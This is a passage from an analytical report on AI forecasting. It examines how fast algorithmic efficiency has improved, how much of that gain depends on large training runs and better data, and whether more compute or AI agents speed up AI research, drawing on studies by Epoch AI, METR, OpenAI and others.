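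Compute and algorithms have improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Many versions of the formula also assume that all labs have equally good algorithms at any one date, and Parker Whitfill showed that this assumption could badly distort the estimate of algorithmic progress. The estimate is too low if the labs with the best algorithms also train the largest models, because some of the gain from algorithms is attributed to compute, and too high if labs with little compute have the better algorithms. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who led one of the studies that Whitfill criticised, accepts that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than that study's estimate.

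Debate now centres on another weakness of the formula, its assumption that a better method saves the same factor of compute in a small run as in a large one.

### The first estimates

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the compute needed to match AlexNet at image recognition fell 44× between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7× a year. Cotra consulted this result for her 2020 forecast. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* later attributed roughly 45% of the progress in image classification to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data.

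In 2024, Epoch AI fitted dozens of statistical models to the results of 231 language models. It estimated that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is about a 2.8× reduction a year, the figure in the earlier table of growth sources. A later update of the data widened the interval to between 1.5× and 64× a year.

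The 2024 study already gave a reason to doubt that algorithmic progress came from a steady stream of new ideas. The transformer alone was worth almost two years of average progress, and the correction to the balance between network size and training text in DeepMind's Chinchilla study was worth another 8 to 16 months. The 2024 study also estimated that 60–95% of the improvement in language models had come from more compute and data, and 5–40% from new algorithms.

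### Gains that grow with the training run

Epoch's estimates add up to a compute saving of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained old and new designs side by side to find out where that saving came from. The old design was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which was standard for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a transformer can process all the tokens in a passage at once.

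They trained both designs on the same web text at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights for the transformer. In the first version of the paper, the modern transformer needed 6.3× less compute than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× less at 3×10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP and including the other advances gave a total reduction in compute of more than 20,000×, close to Epoch's figure.

The saving grows because the two designs follow scaling laws with different exponents. With the same floor on the loss for both, the revised paper estimates an exponent of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a transformer's loss, an LSTM needs compute that grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The saving therefore grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.39, so each tenfold increase in the size of the run multiplies it by about 2.4, even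 without new algorithms.

The revision, from 2026, lowers the total. At 1.3×10²² FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023, it puts the saving at 3,360×, which breaks down as follows:

- 352× from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer.
- 3.7× from the Chinchilla correction. Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most of any extra compute on a larger network. With ten times the compute, their rule gives about 5.4 times the weights and 1.9 times the text. The Chinchilla rule gives roughly three times as much of each.
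- 2.6× from everything else in the total, including 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, a figure Gundlach and colleagues took from other studies.

The first two make up 88% of the total, measured by logarithms. Both help more as runs get larger.

The extrapolation is the weak point of the 2023 estimate. The largest LSTM run used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate extends the LSTM's line to more than 100,000 times as much compute, and a small error in the slope becomes a large error at the end. When Gundlach and colleagues widened and narrowed the gap between the two exponents by a quarter, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and little time on large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the line suggests. The transformer's line may not stay straight either, since its loss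 improved more slowly in larger runs in experiments at around 10²¹ FLOP.

The small-scale results don't require such a leap. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithmic progress over a decade was only about 20×. The FP16 speed per dollar of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs improved by 41% a year, or 31× in ten years, and the slower 33% trend for all GPUs gives 17×. So anyone who trained small networks over that period gained about as much from chips as from algorithms, and perhaps more, while the large algorithmic savings went to companies that could afford large runs.

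This also raises a problem with the definition of algorithmic progress. If labs had adopted the transformer in 2018 and then only trained larger ones, the transformers' advantage over equally capable LSTMs would have grown every year, and the usual measurements would have shown steady algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues find that the same series of models improves by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs but not at all compared with ordinary transformers.

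A forecaster can easily count the transformer's advantage over LSTMs twice. Scaling laws fitted to transformers already include this advantage at large scale, so multiplying compute by a rate of algorithmic progress measured partly against LSTMs adds some of it again. The estimate that effective compute grows 12× a year probably includes some of this double counting.

### Which advances need large runs

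Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) used published results to estimate how much compute individual advances save, in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, the study Josephson summarised. They called an advance compute-dependent if it brings little or no benefit in small training runs but a large benefit in big ones.

| Advance | What it does | Compute saved | Needs large runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Processes all tokens in a passage at once | 20–50× | Yes |
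| Mixture of experts | Sends each token through a few of many sub-networks | 7–11× | Yes |
| Sparse attention | Compares each token with only some of the earlier ones | 4.8–7× | Yes |
| Rotary position encoding | Tells the network how far apart two tokens are | 1.7× | No |
| Layer normalisation | Rescales the values in each layer to keep training stable | 1.7× | No |
| FlashAttention | Fetches data from GPU memory in a better order | None, but runs 2–4× faster | No |

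FlashAttention shows how easily software and hardware gains get mixed up. It is software, but it raises utilisation without changing the number of FLOP, so its gains count towards the chip's real speed.

The team also tested several advances on two small language models, with about 50 million and 110 million weights. Sparse attention made the smaller model about half as efficient as the baseline, but the larger one almost matched it. Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together saved 3.5× on the smaller model and only 1.8× on the larger. That drop is some evidence against the claim that these advances help equally at every scale. But the two models differ in size by only a factor of about two, so we can't infer much from either result about a run a million times larger.

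The other uncertain case is mixture of experts. Gundlach and colleagues treat its compute saving as a constant 2×. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one study that found 7× at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20× at 10²⁰. The two studies differ on the size of the gain, but in both it grows with compute. If they are right, more than 88% of past progress depended on scale.

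Forethought also used the first version of Gundlach's figures to estimate how much efficiency would have improved if training runs had stayed small. With every run held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the total efficiency gain would have been 155×, compared with 21,400× when compute grew as it did. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. Almost all of the 155× comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

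Large runs also help researchers recognise these advances. A lab that tested sparse attention only on a 50-million-weight model would have dropped it. Conversely, Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Forethought argues that enough compute makes the best ideas hard to miss, because even a badly built transformer would beat the best LSTM at 2026 scale.

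### Better data and distillation

Many of the gains that researchers call algorithmic come from better training text. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe (the network design and training settings) and a public text collection. They trained combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

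Six years of better data cut the compute needed by 12×, and six years of better recipes cut it by 3.7×. Together they cut it by about 15×, or 1.57× a year, well short of the 44× that comes from multiplying the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues found the same in their own tests, where a set of changes that should have saved 21.7× saved 7.9×. Combining the advances that labs announce one at a time will therefore overstate the total.

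Training data improved between 2019 and 2025. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection drew on a scrape of the whole web, and its makers trained a program to predict which pages would help a model learn.

Patel and Han give good reasons not to apply their ratio to the largest models. A small network has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen text. A large one can learn from almost any useful text, and strict filtering may leave so little that the network has to train on it many times. Forethought cites a paper which found that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows and eventually reverses. Better training recipes often help by stopping large runs from breaking down, a benefit that does not show up at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The choice of tests also matters. One large collection with code, patents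 and medical papers did worse than the Reddit pages, probably because the tests included no such material.

Nanochat, a small open project that trains a model to match OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019, shows the same mixture of causes. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train, and nanochat costs $73, about 600× less after seven years. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for 6× of this, better learning algorithms for 5×, code tuned to the chips for 2.5× and better data for 8×. The three factors other than hardware multiply to 100×, or about 1.9× a year. Byrnes has never trained a language model and the split is a guess, but the 600× total comes from actual training costs.

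Byrnes also suspects that AI companies count some hardware gains as algorithmic. Suppose a lab buys chips with fast 4-bit arithmetic, and its engineers then work out how to train in 4 bits without losing quality. The lab may count the gain as algorithmic, but the chip's peak speed already includes it. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that algorithmic progress ran at about 4× a year. A forecaster who multiplies that rate by the growth in peak FLOP/s may count such gains twice. Byrnes puts the improvement in the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, at less than 10×, or about 30% a year.

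In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that data has driven most of the measured gains but sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more. The examples include DeepSeek's new form of attention, changes to the network design in Google's Gemma 3n, Muon (a new rule for updating weights), and reinforcement learning. Even reinforcement learning depends heavily on data, because it works only once earlier training has made the model good enough to succeed some of the time.

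Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, produces some of the largest savings in training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of Google's BERT and took 3% of the compute to train. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, although it could not exist without the large one. This is a fair way to measure how much compute a company needs to copy an existing ability, but not how fast the best models improve.

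Most public text collections are drawn from the same scrape of the web, so better selection can only help so much. Labs now pay billions of dollars a year for new data, including text from experts and simulated tasks for reinforcement learning. Nobody outside the labs knows how far model-written text can replace text written by people.

### Catching up with the best models

The highest estimates measure how fast the compute needed for an ability falls after somebody has first reached it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) uses the scores of models from 2023 to 2025 on an index that averages ten tests. For each of a series of scores, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16× a year. The title's figure comes from an average weighted towards the scores with the most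 data, which gave a fall of 57× a year.

Some of these lines are clearly unreliable. One falls 30,000× a year, partly because it starts with Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute. A commenter on the post objected that the whole result came from two wasteful models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. When Scher removed both, the median was still 16× and the average was 44×, so those two models don't explain the median.

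Two other objections are stronger. Developers increasingly train their models towards well-known tests, so newer models can be less capable than their scores suggest. Newer models also use more computation on each answer. Scher's own check compares two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers, which offset some of the saving in training.

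Scher's overall guess is 20× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 200×. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after training on an estimated 3.8×10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 a model would reach 65 with about 1.9×10²³ FLOP, and the critic predicted 3×10²³ FLOP. These predictions differ by a factor of about 1.6, much less than their argument suggests.

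In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, for 809 models from across the field, released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a statistical model to split each score into parts due to training compute, release date, developer and factors specific to that model.

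Progress shared by the whole field cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods in the data, whose midpoints are about 19 months apart. That is about 3.5× a year. For the best models, compute explained 80–90% of performance, and growth in compute alone could account for the entire improvement.

That last result probably overstates compute's contribution. It compares Llama 2 70B, the best model in the data for the year to September 2023, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The much stronger GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the data must lack it. Compute grew nearly 5,000× between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. At Epoch AI's long-run rate for the largest models, 4.2× a year, it would have grown about 10× in those 19 months. With 7.5× from shared progress, compute would then account for a little over half of the gain. This correction is rough, but the data also stop before most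 reasoning models came out, so they miss another source of algorithmic gains.

Below the frontier, algorithms and data matter far more. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50× in at most 27 months, or roughly 6× a year. With smaller developers included, it fell 8,000×, or more than 50× a year, which is close to Scher's highest figure. Compared with small developers' models, Microsoft's got about 60 times as much out of their compute and DeepSeek's got 2.3 times as much. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on synthetic data, which probably explains part of its lead.

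### Why the estimates differ so much

The table converts the main results to yearly rates.

| Estimate | Ability | Scale | Models | Compute saved per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | Predicting text | 10¹⁶ FLOP | Their own small networks | 1.35× |
| Patel and Han | Easy tests | 10¹⁹ FLOP | Published recipes and text collections | 1.6× |
| Hernandez and Brown | Recognising photographs | Compute to match AlexNet | Published image networks | 1.7× |
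| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | Predicting text | Typical notable model of each year | The same small networks | 2.1× |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Predicting text | All sizes | 231 language models | 2.8× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Academic questions | All sizes | 809 models, shared progress only | About 3.5× |
| Ho and colleagues | 38 tests combined | Largest models | Most capable models, without distilled ones | 6× |
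| Scher | Ten tests combined | Cheapest model at each score | Any model, including distilled ones | 16–60× |

Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress can differ and all be correct because they measure different things. They are higher for passing tests than for predicting text, since developers can train towards a test and reasoning techniques raise test scores without making a model better at predicting text. They increase with scale because the transformer's advantage also grows. They are much higher when researchers include small models that learned from larger ones.

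Writing for Epoch AI in 2026, Ho gave a best guess of 10× a year, with a range of 2× to 50×. This includes gains from post-training, which most of the studies capture poorly. Epoch reckons that, on some tests, the roughly tenfold compute saving from early reasoning models was as large as the gain from the transformer. One modest check supports a lower rate of 2–5× a year. OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but did far better on a test of general knowledge.

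Ho also offers the best argument against a 10× yearly rate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies that DeepSeek's methods are a million times as efficient, yet the two networks do not look that different. Better data and gains that grow with scale explain some of the discrepancy, but Ho is not sure that they explain all of it.

The 10× figure fits the evidence on catching up to the best models better than the evidence on improving them. A forecaster should use a rate somewhere above 10× to predict when a given ability will come within reach of a small or malicious company. For predicting how fast the best models will improve, the evidence better supports about 3× to 6×, and part of that would disappear if training runs stopped growing.

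### Faster matrix multiplication

Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that OpenAI published an AI-generated method in October 2026 that multiplies two very large n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 operations. The ordinary method takes about n³, and decades of work had lowered the exponent only to about 2.37. Outside researchers have since proved the October result independently, and a second OpenAI paper, in November, proved that no method can have a lower exponent. Nearly all the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, so this could in principle be the largest algorithmic saving ever. For matrices 4,096 wide, n³ is 512 times n^2.25. But the actual number of operations is n^2.25 multiplied by a constant. If that constant is above about 500, the ordinary method still takes fewer operations at that size, and earlier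 methods with low exponents had constants far too large for practical use. GPU matrix cores also have the ordinary method built into their circuits, while fast methods usually need more additions and more memory traffic, which already limits chips' speed. Fast methods also tend to magnify rounding errors, which is a serious problem in 8-bit arithmetic. The method will therefore lower the cost of a training run only if someone finds a version that runs faster than the ordinary one on real chips for matrices a few thousand wide.

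### An experiment that would settle it

The most useful experiment would compare old and new training methods side by side in much larger runs. It could use Patel and Han's design, adding runs of 10²¹ and 10²³ FLOP and harder tests, such as programming, alongside the easy ones. If the gap between the 2019 and 2025 recipes widens with each tenfold increase in compute, algorithmic progress depends on growing training runs, and a forecast of slower chip progress should also include slower algorithmic progress. If the gap stays the same, labs could keep improving their models on a fixed stock of chips for as long as they kept finding new ideas.

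A large AI company could afford such a test. At the rental prices given earlier, a run of 5×10²⁵ FLOP costs between $50 million and $230 million, so a run of 10²³ FLOP costs between $100,000 and $460,000. Testing every combination of four recipes and four text collections would take 16 runs and cost about $2 million to $7 million, before the cost of tuning each recipe. At its projected 2025 rate, OpenAI would spend the higher amount on research compute in about seven hours.

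Improving the comparison between LSTMs and transformers would be far cheaper. A run of 10²⁰ FLOP costs a few hundred dollars at the same prices, and perhaps a few thousand if an LSTM uses the chips inefficiently. Runs of that size would replace a thousandfold range of the extrapolation with measurements. Gundlach and colleagues did their final experiments in three days on eight GPUs from 2017.

Post-training is harder to test from outside because labs publish almost nothing about how much compute they use for reinforcement learning. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how fast the compute needed to reach a given score is falling. A single lab could fill much of this gap by reporting its reinforcement learning compute for two or three successive models, and each model's scores.

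## Whether faster hardware speeds up research

Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, mostly on the same kinds of chips that labs use for training. If faster GPUs speed up this work, a forecast that multiplies the hardware trend by a fixed rate of algorithmic progress leaves out part of the hardware's effect. If researchers are mainly short of ideas, faster GPUs do little more than allow larger training runs.

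### The research cycle

A researcher has an idea, writes code to test it, runs an experiment and studies the result, which often suggests the next idea. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on its own staff, researchers at a large company also have to write tests that measure whether a model improved, build software to run the idea at scale, catch bugs during training and add the successful ideas to a main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest.

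A faster GPU shortens only the experiment stage of a research cycle. Suppose a cycle takes ten days: three for the idea and design, three for the code, three for the experiment and one for the analysis. A chip that is twice as fast saves a day and a half, so the researcher can complete about 18% more cycles a year. Even an infinitely fast chip would allow only 43% more. This is Amdahl's law again, with people's time limiting the speedup instead of memory and network delays.

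The proportions vary a lot between projects. METR interviewed two prolific contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. They had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and one had tinkered for about 20 hours before seeing any sign that an idea worked. A training run in this contest takes only minutes, so faster chips would have saved them little time. Faster chips would save much more time for a team that needs a three-week run to test each new network design.

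Researchers also rarely sit idle while an experiment runs. Someone with several projects can write code for one while a model for another trains, so a shorter wait saves less time than the example suggests.

### One experiment sooner, or more at once

A lab can speed up experiments with faster chips or with more of them, but the two are not always interchangeable. They are interchangeable when a researcher compares twelve learning rates (which control the size of each update to the weights) in separate runs. If each run takes a day on one chip, twelve chips finish the set in a day, and so do six chips that are twice as fast.

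When each experiment depends on the result of the one before, faster chips help but extra chips do not. A researcher tracking down why training became unstable, for example, has to see one result before choosing the next test. If each test takes a day on one chip, twelve tests take twelve days even with twelve chips, because eleven are always idle. On a chip twice as fast, they take six days.

A lab can use extra chips to gain some speed by running experiments it may not need. If a test has two possible results, and the researcher already knows what to try after each, three chips can run the test and both follow-ups together, completing two steps in the time of one. Completing three steps in that time takes seven chips, and ten steps takes 1,023. The most informative results are often surprises, for which nobody has a follow-up ready.

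Splitting a single experiment across more chips also saves time, within the same limits as for a full training run.

The total computing power that labs can buy has grown much faster than the speed of a single chip. Labs have therefore increased the number of experiments they can run at once more than the speed at which they can run experiments that depend on each other's results.

### Labour and compute in one formula

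Economists often describe output that needs two inputs with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. Davidson applies it to AI research in the Forethought note on compute bottlenecks:

speed of research = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour, both as multiples of today's level. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The exponent ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes. When ρ is below zero, a shortage of one input caps what the other can achieve.

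With equal weights (α = 0.5) and ρ = −0.2, doubling compute and leaving labour alone gives

[0.5 × 2^(−0.2) + 0.5 × 1]^(−5) = 0.935^(−5) ≈ 1.4

so research runs about 1.4 times as fast. Doubling both inputs would make it exactly twice as fast. If labour becomes unlimited while compute stays fixed, the term L^(−0.2) shrinks to zero, which leaves 0.5^(−5) = 32. On today's chips, no number of AI researchers could then speed up research more than 32-fold.

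The same formula gives the value of better hardware at each level of labour.

| Research labour | Speed of research on today's compute | Further gain from doubling compute |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1× | 1.4× |
| 10× | 2.8× | 1.5× |
| 100× | 6× | 1.6× |
| 1,000× | 10× | 1.7× |
| Unlimited | 32× | 2× |

If Davidson's numbers are roughly right, faster chips become more valuable to research as AI supplies more of the labour.

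The 1.4× barely depends on ρ, ranging from 1.33× at ρ = −1 to 1.41× at ρ = 0. The ceiling is much more sensitive to ρ. An estimate for American manufacturing corresponds to ρ of about −0.4, which would cap research at about 6 times today's speed. Davidson expects the value for AI research to lie between −0.2 and 0 and doubts that factories are a good guide. The economic estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to machines changed by a factor of about two, while a software intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more.

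The weights matter too, and equal weights are only an assumption. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that if a lab spends its money efficiently, the share it spends on an input equals the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1%. For a lab that spends two-thirds of its research budget on compute, α is two-thirds. Doubling compute then speeds up research by about 1.6×, and the ceiling with unlimited labour falls from 32× to less than 8×. With a higher weight on compute, faster GPUs help more and extra researchers help less.

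When AI agents do part of the work, better chips raise both L and K, because the agents run on GPUs too. With equal weights on L and K, chips twice as good would make research about 1.7× as fast if agents supplied half of the research labour, and 2× as fast if they supplied all of it. Agents also compete with experiments for chips. As Cunningham and colleagues note, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

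None of these speedups lasts on its own, because ideas get harder to find. After a one-time doubling of compute, progress speeds up and then slows again.

### Estimates from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far compute and labour can replace each other in AI research. Their data consist of 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

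Their method is to observe how labs responded as wages rose and the price of compute fell. If labs used much more compute per employee, compute can probably substitute for people. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this response. When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab uses σ% more compute per employee. σ is related to Davidson's exponent ρ by σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so ρ = −0.2 means σ = 0.83. Compute and labor are mostly substitutes when σ is above 1 and mostly complements when it is below 1.

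Whitfill and Wu got incompatible estimates of σ from two measures of research compute. Measuring compute in FLOP gave 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes. Measuring it by how many experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models gave −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get more large experiments.

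A hypothetical example explains the disagreement. Over some period, wages double, the price of a FLOP falls by three-quarters, the largest training run grows a hundredfold, and a lab ends up spending a larger share of its budget on compute. A FLOP now costs one-eighth as much relative to staff, and the lab has bought enough additional compute to raise its share of the budget, as a buyer would if compute could replace staff. But an experiment at one-tenth the size of the largest run now costs 25 times as much, or 12.5 times as much relative to staff. The lab still spent a growing share of its budget on these experiments, as a buyer would if it could not do without them.

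The data are not good enough to show which of these readings is right. The staff counts include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job adverts and salary websites. The weakest figure is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu assumed was one-third of training compute at every lab in every year, based on a single press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu later estimated that most of OpenAI's compute spending that year went on experiments, which implies a very different ratio.

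A wrong ratio doesn't matter if it stays constant, but a changing one could distort both answers. The assumption is particularly damaging to the version based on large experiments, because it fixes the number of those experiments over time. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, so it is not surprising that this version explains 98% of the variation. Whitfill and Wu urge caution about both results. A year later, in a paper they co-wrote with Cunningham, they called the findings inconclusive.

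Past growth in compute is another reason to doubt that labour and compute strictly need each other. The compute for experiments must have grown by many orders of magnitude along with training compute, while lab staffs grew far less. Suppose experiment compute grew a millionfold and staff a hundredfold. With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, people would now be so scarce relative to chips that doubling compute would speed up research by only about 9%. Yet labs still devote most of their research compute to experiments and describe compute as a limit.

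One explanation is that experiments have to grow along with the models, so the number of useful experiments has grown much less than the number of FLOP. But Davidson's historical argument counts against the strict version of this, in which useful experiments must grow in size as fast as the largest training runs. Another explanation is that compute replaces labour more easily than ρ = −0.2 implies, as in the first of Whitfill and Wu's results. The history is easiest to explain if useful experiments get larger over time, but more slowly than the largest training runs.

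### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI ran more experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 than at any time since it began tracking the figure in January 2025. The increase coincided with growing use of Codex, its coding agent. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation ran 3.1 workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as a workday.

OpenAI's November update, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that between March and October, the share of researchers' delegated tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI warned that some of the rise may come from researchers learning which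 tasks to delegate.

The gains are uneven across the research cycle. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, but only 35% of requests to launch one and 25% of requests to write code for running trained models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents therefore shorten several steps that a faster GPU does not. When those steps take less time, the experiment takes up a larger share of the cycle, so a faster chip saves a larger share of the total time. In the ten-day example, if agents halved the time for coding and analysis, a chip twice as fast would raise the number of cycles by 23% instead of 18%.

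OpenAI expects the same. In its September report, it calls compute "another gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles shrink. But the company also acknowledges that its available compute had grown significantly since 2025, so the record number of experiments could be due to more chips per person, agents that write code faster, or both. OpenAI has no comparison group that received only one of these. More experiments also don't guarantee more discoveries, particularly if agents make it easy to run tests that nobody would have bothered with before.

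An unplanned change in August is better evidence of whether OpenAI has chips to spare. The company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments, and in the following week the GPUs allocated to reinforcement-learning work on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. They evidently had other experiments ready to run, which suggests that a shortage of compute was holding back at least some of the work. The replacement experiments may have been less valuable, though, since any lab would rather run a mediocre experiment than leave a GPU idle.

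OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers, to separate questions, were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its headcount. If both answers measure the value of the same agents, losing 30% of the compute is about as bad as losing 40% of the people. In the CES formula with ρ = −0.2, this implies that compute carries about 59% of the weight. The agents then give a speedup of about 1.24×, and the maximum speedup from unlimited labour on fixed compute is about 14×. These numbers are rough because the questions were hypothetical and about small teams, but the respondents work with both inputs every day.

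Evidence from Anthropic suggests a larger effect. Staff who used its most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express, while METR estimated roughly a doubling for the company as a whole. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the company-wide estimate ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4× when other labs' models are included.

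The formula predicts a gap between personal and company-wide speedups when compute is scarce. With equal weights on labour and compute, 12 times the labour on the same compute would speed up research about 3×. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, the speedup would be about 2×. The agreement with METR's estimate may be a coincidence. Infobae reports that METR considered the staff polls very weak evidence. Benchmark progress also depends on training compute as well as research.

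Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI now helps research enough for progress to speed itself up without more chips or people. They used Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, on which a score rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows 2.7-fold. For progress to speed itself up, a 6.5-point rise would have to make research about 2.7 times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point. They estimated that the actual gain since the launch of coding agents was about 9% per point, or 1.8-fold per 6.5 points, and found that it was rising. On that estimate, faster progress still needed growing inputs, including compute, in September 2026. The 9% comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, so it could easily be wrong by enough to change the answer.

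### Agents on a small training problem

The NanoGPT speedrun makes it possible to compare the costs of labour and compute directly. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed level of error on eight H100s as fast as they can. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that recent contributors needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

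In a study published in July 2026, METR had six AI models try to improve on a record from March. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own running costs and on experiments, with constant access to 32 H100s. METR then reran every claimed improvement to remove lucky results, because training times vary slightly between runs.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up in the reruns. The best two models made modest gains that did hold up, about 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5, equal to one or two typical human contributions. Experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR attributes part of that to its own set-up, which gave the agents so many GPUs that they probably ran more tests than they needed.

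METR summarises performance with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and human experts would achieve the same improvement. Human experts are better value only above that budget. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300 (for Opus 4.8), but they depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If people needed $10,000 for a 1% improvement instead of $2,500, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $14,400.

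If the price of GPU time halved, a run that spent 70–90% of its money on experiments would cost 35–45% less. But METR found that cutting the agents' costs would not change the horizons dramatically and probably would not raise the agents' best speedup. Compute made up most of the cost, but the agents seem to have stalled for lack of good ideas. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, mostly small changes to a few settings. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two best models' ideas, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

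The human contestants had a similar problem but spent far less. The two METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPU time across all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Agents generate tests much faster than people but choose among them less well, so they use more compute to find each improvement.

An evaluation with more open-ended goals found the same weakness. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team led from Princeton gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of compute and model credits. The agents dropped their most ambitious goals within a day, and the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Both runs ended with less than half of the credits spent, so a larger budget would not have helped.

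AI models are improving quickly, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* cautions that the newest generation of models could change the NanoGPT results. The NanoGPT contest is also unusual because its training runs take minutes, while some of the most valuable algorithmic advances help only in large runs. A lack of compute could therefore limit research on large models, even if research on small models is short of ideas.

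### Varying the compute per researcher

Cunningham and colleagues propose that labs randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. Random assignment would avoid the problem in OpenAI's data, where compute and the use of agents rose together.

The differences in compute would have to be large. The table applies the CES formula, with equal weights, to the values of σ discussed above, starting from a team whose labour and compute are in balance.

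| Compute and labour are | σ | Research speed with twice the compute | With one-tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good substitutes (Whitfill and Wu, counting FLOP) | 2.58 | 1.5× | 0.46× |
| Weak complements (Davidson's example) | 0.83 | 1.4× | 0.28× |
| Strict complements (Whitfill and Wu, counting large experiments) | about 0 | 1× | 0.1× |

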